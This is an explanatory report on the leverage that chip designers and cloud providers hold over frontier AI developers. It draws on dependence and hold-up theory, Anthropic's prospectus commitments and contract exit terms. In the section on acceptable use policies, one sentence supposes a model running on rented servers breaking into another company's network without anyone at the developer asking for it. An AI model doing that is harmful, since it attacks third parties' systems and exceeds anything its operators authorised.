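# Cloud and chip suppliers' leverage over frontier AI developers, and whether it turns into regulation

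## What is supplier leverage, and how does it differ from regulation?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability available. This takes enormous amounts of compute, meaning chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all of their compute from other companies, and they also reach many of their customers through other companies. Supplier leverage is the influence these companies have over a developer because losing what they provide would seriously harm the developer.

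Suppliers can influence AI developers without legal authority. A cloud provider, which rents out compute in its own data centres, can decline to renew an AI company's contract, raise its price or attach a condition, although it cannot fine the company or pass a law against it. A developer with no other supplier has to take that power seriously. This kind of influence is informal control, whereas a formal rule is a duty that comes from a statute, a regulation or a binding government order. Informal control sometimes turns into formal rules, and sometimes the supplier buys the company it supplies. It can also continue for a long time without either happening.

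### The supply chain

The supply chain starts with chip designers. Nvidia sells the graphics processors (GPUs) that most of the industry uses, while Google designs its own alternative, the tensor processing unit (TPU). *Who owns the world's compute?*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts Google's share of all AI compute sold since 2022 at around 25%, about three quarters of it TPUs. The other big cloud companies rely mostly on Nvidia. Google also sells TPU systems to other data-centre operators, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), but a developer that switched from Nvidia to TPUs would be buying from a company that builds rival models.

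Nvidia and Google rely on contract chipmakers, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), because neither runs a chip factory. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9%. ANI's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines, which serve the demand for AI servers, had no spare capacity. New factories elsewhere will not end the dependence on Taiwan soon. Anthropic told investors in its revised prospectus that efforts to build enough advanced capacity outside Taiwan are still at an early stage, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

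Cloud providers buy chips, install them and rent them out. Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share of the cloud infrastructure market at 26% in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's at 19% and Google's at 16%. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) puts Oracle at 4% and the AI specialist CoreWeave at 2%. These figures cover ordinary business computing as well as AI. For AI chips alone, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta has no cloud division, so outside developers could rent less than that 71%.

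Among frontier developers, outside suppliers have leverage mostly over OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to parent companies that own huge amounts of hardware. SpaceX, which bought the developer xAI, runs its own data centres and rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google.

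Suppliers at the far end of the chain distribute models to customers. A company that already buys computing from Amazon can use Anthropic's Claude models through an Amazon service called Bedrock. Apple's and Google's app stores similarly distribute chatbot apps on phones. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google, which kept roughly 16 cents of each dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Amazon and Google also rent computing capacity to Anthropic, own part of the company and compete with it. Anthropic listed among its risk factors that cloud providers could favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

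Switching suppliers is hard, partly because the spare capacity may not exist, and a developer looking for it has to bid against richer companies that want it for their own models. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *What the OpenAI/Microsoft and Anthropic/Amazon Deals Reveal about Power, Optionality and Value*, also points out that once engineers have tuned a family of models to one type of chip, shifting the training elsewhere takes significant effort and may reduce performance somewhat.

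These conditions interest people who want governments to steer AI. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argue that compute suits this purpose because it is detectable and measurable, because a very small number of companies control key steps in making it, and because someone can physically give chips to one user and withhold them from another. A private company can withhold chips just as effectively as a government can.

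### Power as dependence

The standard account of this kind of power comes from sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or group "powerful" without saying over whom. Power, he argued, belongs to a relationship. It comes from dependence, which he defined with two variables. B's dependence on A rises with how much B cares about the goals that A can help or hinder, and it falls with how easily B can reach those goals some other way, counting the cost of the other way. He then set the two equal:

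Pab = Dba

Emerson defines the power of A over B as equal to the dependence of B on A. By this definition, a cloud provider's power over a developer grows as the developer needs more compute and shrinks as other clouds offer it. Emerson left the exact form of the relationship to empirical work, so the equation can be used to predict whether power will rise or fall, but not by how much.

He measured power by the resistance that A *could* overcome, whether or not A ever tries. Leverage can therefore exist without a visible dispute, which makes it difficult to study. A developer that never quarrels with its cloud provider may be under no pressure, or may have dropped plans its provider would dislike. He also did not limit power to one domain. Someone who depends on another person for affection might give way on something unrelated, and a developer that depends on a supplier for chips might likewise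 give way on which products it launches.

Dependence runs in both directions, so there is a second equation, Pba = Dab, meaning that B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. For example, a supplier that has built data centres for one huge customer depends on that customer. Emerson called the difference between the two powers the power advantage. He argued that equal dependence does not cancel out, because two parties who badly need each other can each exert a great deal of control over the other.

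If A has the advantage, Emerson's scheme allows exactly four ways of restoring balance:

1. B can come to want less of what A offers. A developer might find ways to train good models with less compute.
2. B can find other sources, by signing with a second cloud provider or building its own data centres.
3. A can come to want more of what B offers, for instance because the developer's models bring in cloud customers.
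4. A can lose its alternatives to B, typically because B forms a coalition with others in the same position. Developers who agreed to boycott a cloud provider would probably run into competition law.

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, applied this reasoning to companies and other organisations and called it resource dependence theory. *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power* (Jaquette), written for students, lists their three sources of dependence: how important the resource is, how few alternatives there are, and how much discretion the supplier has over who gets it. Pfeffer and Salancik added the third, discretion, to Emerson's theory. Every organisation needs electricity and few can shop around for it, but the electric company has little power over them because it cannot simply refuse to sell. Cloud providers and chip designers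 have far more freedom to choose their customers.

The theory also predicts that dependent organisations will try the least constraining options first, to keep their autonomy. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, list the options from least to most constraining: find alternative suppliers, grow large, join an association, form an alliance, offer the supplier a board seat, and merge. A large company can also call on the government for help. Davis and Cobb give the example of a Michigan real estate firm that faced an unwanted takeover and got the state legislature to pass a law preventing it.

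### The hold-up problem

Dependence can also grow after two companies sign a deal. If one company has made an investment it can't recover or easily redirect, the other can use that to extract better terms, which is called hold-up. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains hold-up using the example of a printing press.

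The owner installs the press for a publisher at a rent of $5,500 a day, which just covers the $4,000 daily cost of the machine and the $1,500 cost of running it. Once the press is installed, the owner could recover the equivalent of only $1,000 a day of the machine's cost by moving it elsewhere. Only one other publisher could use it where it is, and would pay at most $3,500 a day. The first publisher can therefore claim that business is bad and push the rent down to just over $3,500. The owner would lose nearly $2,000 a day but still be better off accepting. Without the other publisher, the rent could fall to about $2,500, at which point the owner would do just as well to move the press.

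The press owner can also threaten the newspaper. A newspaper with no other press available loses a lot if printing stops, so the owner can allege a breakdown or high maintenance costs and demand more than $5,500. Neither side needs a monopoly in the ordinary sense to do this; there may have been plenty of presses and publishers to choose from before they signed.

In frontier AI, both suppliers and developers make sunk investments. A cloud provider that builds a data centre around one developer's needs is like the press owner, and it can protect itself with a take-or-pay commitment, which is a customer's promise to pay for capacity even if it goes unused. A developer that has tuned its models to one supplier's chips is closer to the newspaper, because it could choose among several suppliers at the start but has fewer practical options now.

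Klein and colleagues see two remedies, a long-term contract or common ownership. It is hard to write a contract that covers every contingency, and courts are slow and expensive. Some firms also pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise want, to improve their bargaining position. A developer that spreads its work over several clouds may be doing something similar.

### A supplier's decision and a regulator's

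A supplier or a regulator might require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, but the developer's position would be quite different in the two cases.

Regulators and suppliers get their power from different sources. Emerson treated authority as legitimised power that a group attaches to a role and confines to certain channels. A regulator has this kind of power, because a statute creates the office and limits what it may ask for. A supplier's power comes from a contract and from the developer's lack of alternatives. Within the general law, the supplier can ask for anything the developer would rather concede than lose the supply.

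Regulators usually have to explain their decisions, too. US agencies already make many of their rules by notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft and takes objections before it acts. Heim and colleagues recommend this process as a safeguard for government control of compute, along with public reports on what the agency has done. A supplier has to give reasons only if its contract requires them. For example, SpaceX's agreement to rent capacity to Anthropic runs until May 2029, but either party can cancel it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which describes SpaceX's prospectus.

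Regulation and supplier leverage probably differ most in the options for appeal. Judicial review lets a company ask a court to strike down a regulator's order. A developer can sue its supplier for breaking a contract, but refusing to renew a contract doesn't break it, and competition law helps only in some cases. Even a strong claim may be resolved too late to help. Klein and colleagues observe that the press owner's threat to remove the machine is credible even when it is illegal, because the publisher suffers at once and a lawsuit takes time.

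Regulations also apply to whole classes of companies. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, whoever trains them. A cloud provider can treat customers differently. Even if its acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the service, is worded to cover everyone, the provider can waive a term for one customer and enforce it against another. Large developers also negotiate their own contracts.

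Finally, statutes are public, while commercial terms mostly stay private. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic's two largest compute deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those suppliers' filings only as part of much larger totals. This secrecy makes private control harder to distinguish from public control, because officials can pressure a supplier informally and the developer then sees only a business decision.

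### Five possible outcomes

Supplier leverage can lead to five outcomes, and more than one can hold at the same time.

1. Control stays private. Suppliers go on setting conditions by contract and no government steps in.
2. Law adopts the private standard. Legislators or regulators take a condition that suppliers already impose and make it binding on developers generally, including those that own their data centres.
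3. Law obliges the supplier to enforce. A government might impose a know-your-customer duty, under which cloud providers must verify who their customers are and keep or report records about them. The supplier becomes a gatekeeper, a private party that can prevent misconduct by withholding something the wrongdoer needs.
4. Law restrains the supplier. The electric company that may not refuse a customer is the model here.
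5. The supplier becomes an owner, and what used to be a bargain between two companies becomes a matter of management inside one.

Only the middle three are regulation, and they affect the supplier's power very differently. When the state adopts a private standard, the supplier's enforcement matters less because the state can enforce the rule itself. A duty to enforce backs the supplier's enforcement with the state's authority. Restraint removes the discretion that made the supplier powerful. It would therefore mean little to find that leverage "turns into regulation" without identifying which kind.

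Economists and sociologists both give reasons to expect ownership. Klein and colleagues assume that as investments become more specialised, the cost of writing and enforcing contracts generally rises faster than the cost of running everything in one firm. Pfeffer and Salancik thought companies merge to gain control over what they depend on, whether or not the merger is efficient. Davis and Cobb object that Pfeffer and Salancik's evidence compares whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for individual firms. Corporate strategy also changed, and by the 1990s spinoffs and outsourcing had replaced growth and diversification as the dominant approaches.

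Ownership also varies in how much control it gives. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic by early 2026 and held its stake as convertible notes and non-voting preferred stock, according to Fortune (2026). That stake gives Amazon a large financial interest in Anthropic's success but no shareholder vote on the company's conduct.

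## How much do AI developers and their suppliers depend on each other?

Anthropic had to describe its supplier contracts in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so outsiders know much less about its contracts. Anthropic's figures need dates because the prospectus has had several versions. Reuters saw a confidential draft in September, the public version came out on 26 October, and Anthropic amended it in November after signing more deals.

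### What Anthropic has promised to buy

By mid-November, Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. About half of that is due by the end of 2030. Commitments without a fixed dollar amount add another $150 billion to $175 billion. For comparison, Reuters found $54.6 billion in non-cancellable hosting and computing commitments at the end of 2025.

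The September draft had a lower total, at least $518 billion, and Anthropic told investors that about 80% of it was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* lists four commitments that account for that 80%, totaling $413.7 billion. The minimums were $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31.4 billion for Microsoft, and equipment leases related to the chip company Broadcom came to $161.2 billion. The rest was mainly capacity from SpaceX, for up to $84.5 billion, which Anthropic could largely cancel, and more than $20 billion with the chip designer AMD.

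Several of these amounts had grown by the October filing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* gives the newer figures for five suppliers:

| Supplier | Amount | Must Anthropic pay if it uses less? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Largely yes |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, through 2029 | Only for an initial period |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion, through 2033 | Yes |
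| Amazon | At least $110 billion, through 2036 | Yes |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Yes |

Leaving out SpaceX, these contracts come to $430.6 billion, or 48% of the November total. The firm share is probably higher, because the November total also includes newer leases and contracts with smaller clouds. The newsletter thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal figure of up to $86 billion for Nvidia chips rented from two of these smaller clouds, Nscale and Lambda. It would still be wrong to apply the draft's 80% to the later totals. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* similarly warns that an $807 billion estimate circulating in late October mixed firm commitments with spending that might never happen.

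Anthropic's orders are very large for a company of its size. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* puts the part due before the end of 2030 at $447.5 billion, as of the 2 November amendment, or about $105 billion a year if spread evenly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, or about $68 billion a year at that pace. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing quickly to pay for what it has already ordered.

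Anthropic uses several suppliers, running its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It manages the chips as one pool and moves work to wherever it is most productive. Each supplier in the table accounts for less than a fifth of the November total. But the suppliers overlap. Broadcom helps design Google's TPUs, as Observer points out, so trouble at Broadcom could affect both Broadcom's own leases and Google's capacity. Most of the advanced chips also come from TSMC, which Anthropic says has at times been unable to meet demand.

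Anthropic told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its use of compute less efficient. Its third-quarter accounts give some idea of the cost. The company swung from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on charges from its donation programme and $5 billion of capacity rented on short-term contracts. CNN Chile reports that this capacity cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. A developer that lost a long-term supplier would have to rent at those higher prices, if it could find enough capacity at all.

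A compute shortage might affect future models first. Less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Anthropic could protect its current products for a while by taking capacity from research, but it would then fall behind its competitors.

### Selling through the cloud providers

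Anthropic also depends on cloud providers for customers. The share of its revenue that came through their marketplaces was 11% in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Marketplace sales kept growing even as the share levelled off. They reached $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026 (48% of $16.29 billion in revenue), more than three times the total for all of 2025.

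The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest on. In 2025, marketplace sales were about $2.16 billion and Reuters calculated the fees at roughly $351 million:

$351 million ÷ $2,160 million = 0.1625

The cloud providers kept about 16 cents of each dollar, and they may keep more now. Anthropic's fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. If all of that increase had gone to the cloud marketplaces, it would equal about 35 cents per dollar of marketplace sales. But the fees also cover other partners, so the cloud providers' share was lower than that.

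The marketplaces' 47% share of Anthropic's 2025 revenue depends slightly on an accounting choice. Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays as revenue and records the marketplace's fee as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic argues that the method is correct because Anthropic sets the prices and delivers the service. If Anthropic subtracted the fees first, the marketplaces' share would fall to about 43%.

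The marketplaces also give the cloud providers less obvious advantages. At the end of 2025, the providers were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, up from 42% a year earlier, and Anthropic warned that a dispute could delay its cash receipts. They can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which is useful to a company selling a rival model. But Anthropic has its own contracts with these customers, so it could try to keep them if a marketplace dropped Claude, although many chose the marketplace because they already had an account there.

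### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs. No single supplier has as large a share of Anthropic's commitments.

OpenAI has been adding other suppliers. It signed with Google in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and with Amazon in November 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the year before.

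The values of some of OpenAI's cloud contracts are public. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported a $300 billion contract with Oracle. Microsoft announced in October that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Amazon announced a $38 billion contract with OpenAI in November, and the two companies added $100 billion to it in February 2026. OpenAI has not published the terms that would show how much of this it must spend, such as minimum payments, cancellation rights and what happens if it uses less than planned. The headline values could include spending that OpenAI can avoid, as Anthropic's SpaceX figure does.

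OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia is even harder to measure. Epoch AI bases its estimate of OpenAI's computing power on a mix of Nvidia GPUs, but OpenAI mostly rents them, so the money reaches Nvidia through cloud providers' purchases. Epoch AI's chip sales data from early 2026 put Nvidia at a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia's profits also suggest that its customers have few good alternatives. Observer puts Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, at up to 75%, compared with about 53% at AMD.

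### Developers' share of the world's compute

A supplier with many customers is hurt less by losing one. Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's AI compute, owned or rented, the leading developers were using at the end of 2025. It measured this in "H100 equivalents", which convert different chips into the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs with the same peak speed.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has 10–15% of the world's operating AI computing capacity. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch AI converted this to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, using the specifications of Nvidia's chips and assumptions about which ones OpenAI had. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents in total, but chips take time to install. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI's share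 before rounding is therefore between 11% and 14%.

The other estimates are rougher. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million H100 equivalents, judging by an OpenAI memo and by Amazon's data-centre campus in Indiana, which had about 500,000. xAI had perhaps 600,000 to 700,000. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used around 20% to 30% of the world's operating compute. Google and Meta owned about a third of all the compute sold, but Epoch AI guesses that their frontier AI divisions used only about half of it. All five developers together probably used less than half of the world's operating compute.

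Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data. Peak speed isn't the same as useful work, and the split inside Google and Meta is largely guesswork. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures also leave out compute that cloud providers use to run those developers' models for the providers' own customers. Including it would add roughly 25% to each developer's total, or perhaps as much as 50% for OpenAI.

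Even with those errors, suppliers as a group had plenty of demand from other customers at the end of 2025. This may not last, because OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year while the world's grew about threefold. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, and these growth rates continue. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doesn't present this as a forecast, and the growth would require enormous spending. If it did happen, developers would find it harder to get spare capacity elsewhere, and suppliers would find it harder to replace them as customers. Each side would depend more on the other, which in Emerson's account gives both more power over each other.

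### Suppliers that depend on one developer

SpaceX already relies heavily on one customer. It reported that an unnamed "Customer B" provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. SpaceX's revenue that quarter was $14.58 billion (Khaleej Times, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, 2026), so Customer B paid about $5 billion, equal to two thirds of the AI division's revenue.

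Anthropic seems to depend on SpaceX almost as much as SpaceX depends on Anthropic. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 ($18.8 billion for the first nine months minus $8.9 billion for the first six). If Bloomberg is right about Customer B, about half of that went to SpaceX. This share is approximate because the two companies may record payments at different times.

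Anthropic's relationship with SpaceX is also very new. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By December, payments could reach about $3.1 billion a month. The $120.5 billion total is a ceiling that the companies can reduce or cancel under certain conditions, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), so SpaceX can't count on the money the way Amazon can.

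The usual measure of how much Oracle and Microsoft depend on AI developers is the order backlog, which is revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned. Oracle (2026) reported a backlog of $664 billion in September, over seven times the revenue it expects this financial year. It did not say how much comes from OpenAI, but OpenAI's reported $300 billion contract would make up about 45% of the backlog if it is still that size and Oracle has delivered little of it. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog.

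Losing OpenAI would hurt Oracle much more than Microsoft, even if OpenAI accounts for the same percentage of each company's backlog. Microsoft has a huge software business that would carry on without OpenAI. Oracle is smaller and has been spending more cash than it brings in, and S&P Global cut its credit rating in July, citing weak cash flow and rising business risk, according to CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*. Backlog also includes revenue expected in future years, so it tends to overstate how much a supplier depends on a customer today, and it is little guide to whether the customer will be able to pay.

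Developers can use a supplier's dependence on them to set conditions. Cerebras, a small American chipmaker, signed a supply agreement with OpenAI in December 2025. In the *Risk Factors* section of its prospectus, Cerebras warns investors that the agreement restricts it from supporting, collaborating with or selling certain products to "certain named competitors" of OpenAI. It doesn't name these competitors there, but describes them as major technology companies and leading participants in the AI industry.

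Cerebras had clear reasons to accept. Two related customers in the United Arab Emirates accounted for 86% of its $510 million revenue in 2025. OpenAI offered a way to depend less on them, and also lent Cerebras $1 billion to build up its technology and manufacturing. But OpenAI can end some or all of the agreement if Cerebras delivers capacity late or fails badly enough on service. If the agreement ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the loan immediately.

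Here the customer has leverage over the supplier. It is limiting whom the chipmaker may serve, which also reduces the alternatives open to the customer's rivals. Cerebras agreed to this, but a developer would struggle to get the same promise from Nvidia, which has many large customers competing for its chips.

### When take-or-pay binds the buyer, and when it exposes the seller

Anthropic has a take-or-pay contract with Amazon that requires it to buy at least $110 billion of services by April 2036. If it buys less, it must still pay Amazon the difference, and it can't cancel unless Amazon commits a material breach, according to Mint's *Explained*.

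The clause costs Anthropic nothing extra as long as it needs more compute than the minimum. Spread evenly, the Google and Amazon minimums come to roughly $27 billion a year. Anthropic's total compute spending in the third quarter was running at about $39 billion a year, so it could meet both minimums by spending about two thirds of that with the two companies. The clause would start to constrain Anthropic if demand for Claude dropped or if Anthropic wanted to move its business elsewhere.

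The second case matters more for leverage. If Google offered to do Amazon's share of the work at half the price, Anthropic would have to pay Google and still owe Amazon the shortfall, so switching would raise its costs until it had met Amazon's minimum. A developer can therefore be tied to one supplier even when others are willing to serve it. The minimum also doesn't require the supplier to sell more than the contracted capacity, so a fast-growing developer still has to negotiate for more.

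The seller takes a different risk, because it has to spend heavily before most of the money comes in, and the buyer may not be able to pay. Anthropic looks able to pay in the short term, because it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fell due in the following year. After that, its ability to pay depends on growth. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast early in 2026 that a company buying compute years ahead could go bankrupt if its revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

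Broadcom says it could owe up to about $43 billion if Anthropic defaults on leases for Broadcom equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Under a $63 billion deal announced in October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy the equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom must pay the difference between 72.5% of the amount still outstanding and the equipment's sale price. For example, if $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $16.25 billion.

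If a developer defaults, its supplier's loss depends on whether another customer wants the equipment. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA considers TPUs harder to lease again than Nvidia's GPUs, because fewer customers can use them. Amazon has a similar problem with its Rainier campus, which it dedicated to Anthropic. Both resemble the installed printing press in Klein and colleagues' example, which was worth much less to anyone other than its first customer. In 2026, compute was scarce and GPU rental prices were up by around 30%, so a supplier could probably have found new customers for most of its capacity. But a developer is most likely to default when demand for AI is falling, and other customers would then be cutting back too.

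Some sellers pass this risk back to their customers. Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, said that in the vast majority of the company's new AI orders, customers pay in advance, bring their own hardware or have a similar arrangement. Prepayments covered about $11.4 billion of Oracle's $28.5 billion capital spending in the quarter to August. A supplier on these terms has less to lose if a large customer leaves, so the customer's size gives it less bargaining power.

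## By what means can a supplier put pressure on a developer?

Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus that its outside compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated", CNA reported. Those are the most direct ways a cloud provider can hurt a developer. A provider can also use its marketplace, its loans and its knowledge of the developer's plans. Chip designers exert pressure differently, because their chips usually sit in someone else's data centre.

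### Suspension under an acceptable use policy

Suspending service is the fastest way to put pressure on a developer, because a cloud provider runs the machines and the network and can cut off a customer almost at once. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all reserve the right to do this in their standard terms when a customer breaks the acceptable use policy. In the 2025 versions, Google may suspend service if the customer hasn't fixed the violation within 24 hours of being asked. Microsoft promises reasonable notice unless it believes it must act immediately. Amazon can suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice, for example if it decides that the customer's use is a security risk or could make Amazon liable.

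The three policies ban similar things, including illegal activity, attacks on computer systems and spam. They limit what customers and their users can do with the service. They don't set standards for a model's behaviour, such as how honest it must be or which safety tests it must pass before release, so a provider that merely disliked a model's opinions would struggle to find a term that covered them. But a model's behaviour could still put its developer in breach. If a model running on rented servers broke into another company's network, the provider could call that an attack on a computer system, even if nobody at the developer had asked for it.

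The cloud companies also publish separate rules for AI services such as Bedrock. These mainly restrict the businesses that use the models.

Frontier developers negotiate their own contracts, which may protect them much more than a supplier's standard terms. Amazon's standard agreement lets it end the relationship for any reason on 30 days' notice. A developer that had to pay Amazon until 2036 would be unlikely to accept that. The developer would also want time to correct a violation, because even a short suspension is expensive. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $184 million a day, and most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by usage. No single provider hosts all of that usage, and a provider that suspended Anthropic would also lose income and alarm its other customers.

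### SpaceX's 90-day exit

SpaceX can end its lease to Anthropic without giving a reason. Under the original terms in SpaceX's May prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the final prospectus in June specified that this right began after the first three months.

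The lease had a nominal value of about $45 billion at the full monthly rate, but the two companies had committed to only about six months, the initial three months plus the notice period. Six months at that rate is $7.5 billion, a sixth of the nominal value.

The companies have since raised the ceiling to $120.5 billion and the full monthly rate to about $3.1 billion. The initial periods of the new agreements end in January and March 2027, and the 90-day exit applies after that. Only the months are public, so estimates of the earliest end dates differ by a few weeks. Cape Fear Advisors suggests early April and the end of May, while Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) suggests late April and late June. Even on the later dates, seven months at the full rate from December would cost $21.7 billion, 18% of the ceiling.

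If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have about three months to replace capacity costing $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as it spent on all its compute in the third quarter. Much of the capacity it has ordered elsewhere is years away or uncertain. About $213.8 billion of its commitments can be cancelled or depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027.

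SpaceX might be able to get a higher price or some other concession from Anthropic just by saying that it was considering giving notice. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has claimed a right to take back compute because of a model's behaviour. *Anthropic's compute week*, by sensemaker, calls this a first for a compute supplier. But the 90-day exit would let SpaceX leave without proving any misconduct.

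The threat is only credible if SpaceX can manage without Anthropic's money. In June, SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence. US rules require a company to publicly file contracts on which its business substantially depends, and SpaceX was explaining why it didn't have to file these. But its claim is plausible while compute is scarce.

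Anthropic can use the same exit. It says it plans to replace expensive short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centres open, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop the SpaceX lease first. If compute became plentiful, Anthropic could threaten to leave unless SpaceX cut its price. Infobae found no report of either company giving notice by mid-November.

### Exit rights in the larger contracts

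The big cloud contracts are much harder for Anthropic to leave. It can generally leave them only after an "uncured material breach", meaning that the supplier has seriously broken the contract and not fixed the problem. It can also cancel individual blocks of Microsoft capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | When Anthropic can leave | When the supplier can leave |
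|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | On 90 days' notice after the initial period | On 90 days' notice after the initial period |
| Broadcom | After a default | After a default |
| Amazon | After an uncured material breach by Amazon | Not reported |
| Google | After an uncured serious breach by Google | Not reported |
| Microsoft | After an uncured material breach by Microsoft, or for undelivered capacity | Not reported |

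Coverage of the prospectus doesn't describe the cloud providers' rights to end their contracts with Anthropic. The providers can probably stop service if Anthropic doesn't pay, as sellers usually can. They are less likely to have a right like SpaceX's to end the contract without a reason, because Anthropic disclosed SpaceX's right and investors would have wanted to know if Amazon or Google had a similar one.

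A developer in financial trouble would be more exposed to supplier pressure, even under a long contract, because a missed payment could give a supplier the right to end the contract or demand new terms. Anthropic's infrastructure costs are largely fixed, while most of its revenue rises and falls with usage. It told investors that slower growth could increase the risk of defaulting on its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit.

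### Capacity and delivery order

A supplier can also put pressure on a developer by delaying or limiting new capacity, without ending existing service. Cloud providers usually deliver a large order in blocks, as chips arrive and buildings get power. A provider that is short of capacity has to decide which customer gets the next block, and whether its own AI lab comes first. It can also refuse to sell more than it has already promised. The developer might not notice for several months, until it has too little capacity to train a model on schedule or serve new customers.

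Anthropic described this as a conflict of interest in its prospectus. Its cloud providers are also its investors and competitors, and their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. It also warned that these relationships could "adversely affect our access to compute", according to Reuters. This applies especially to Google, which needs the same TPUs for Google DeepMind.

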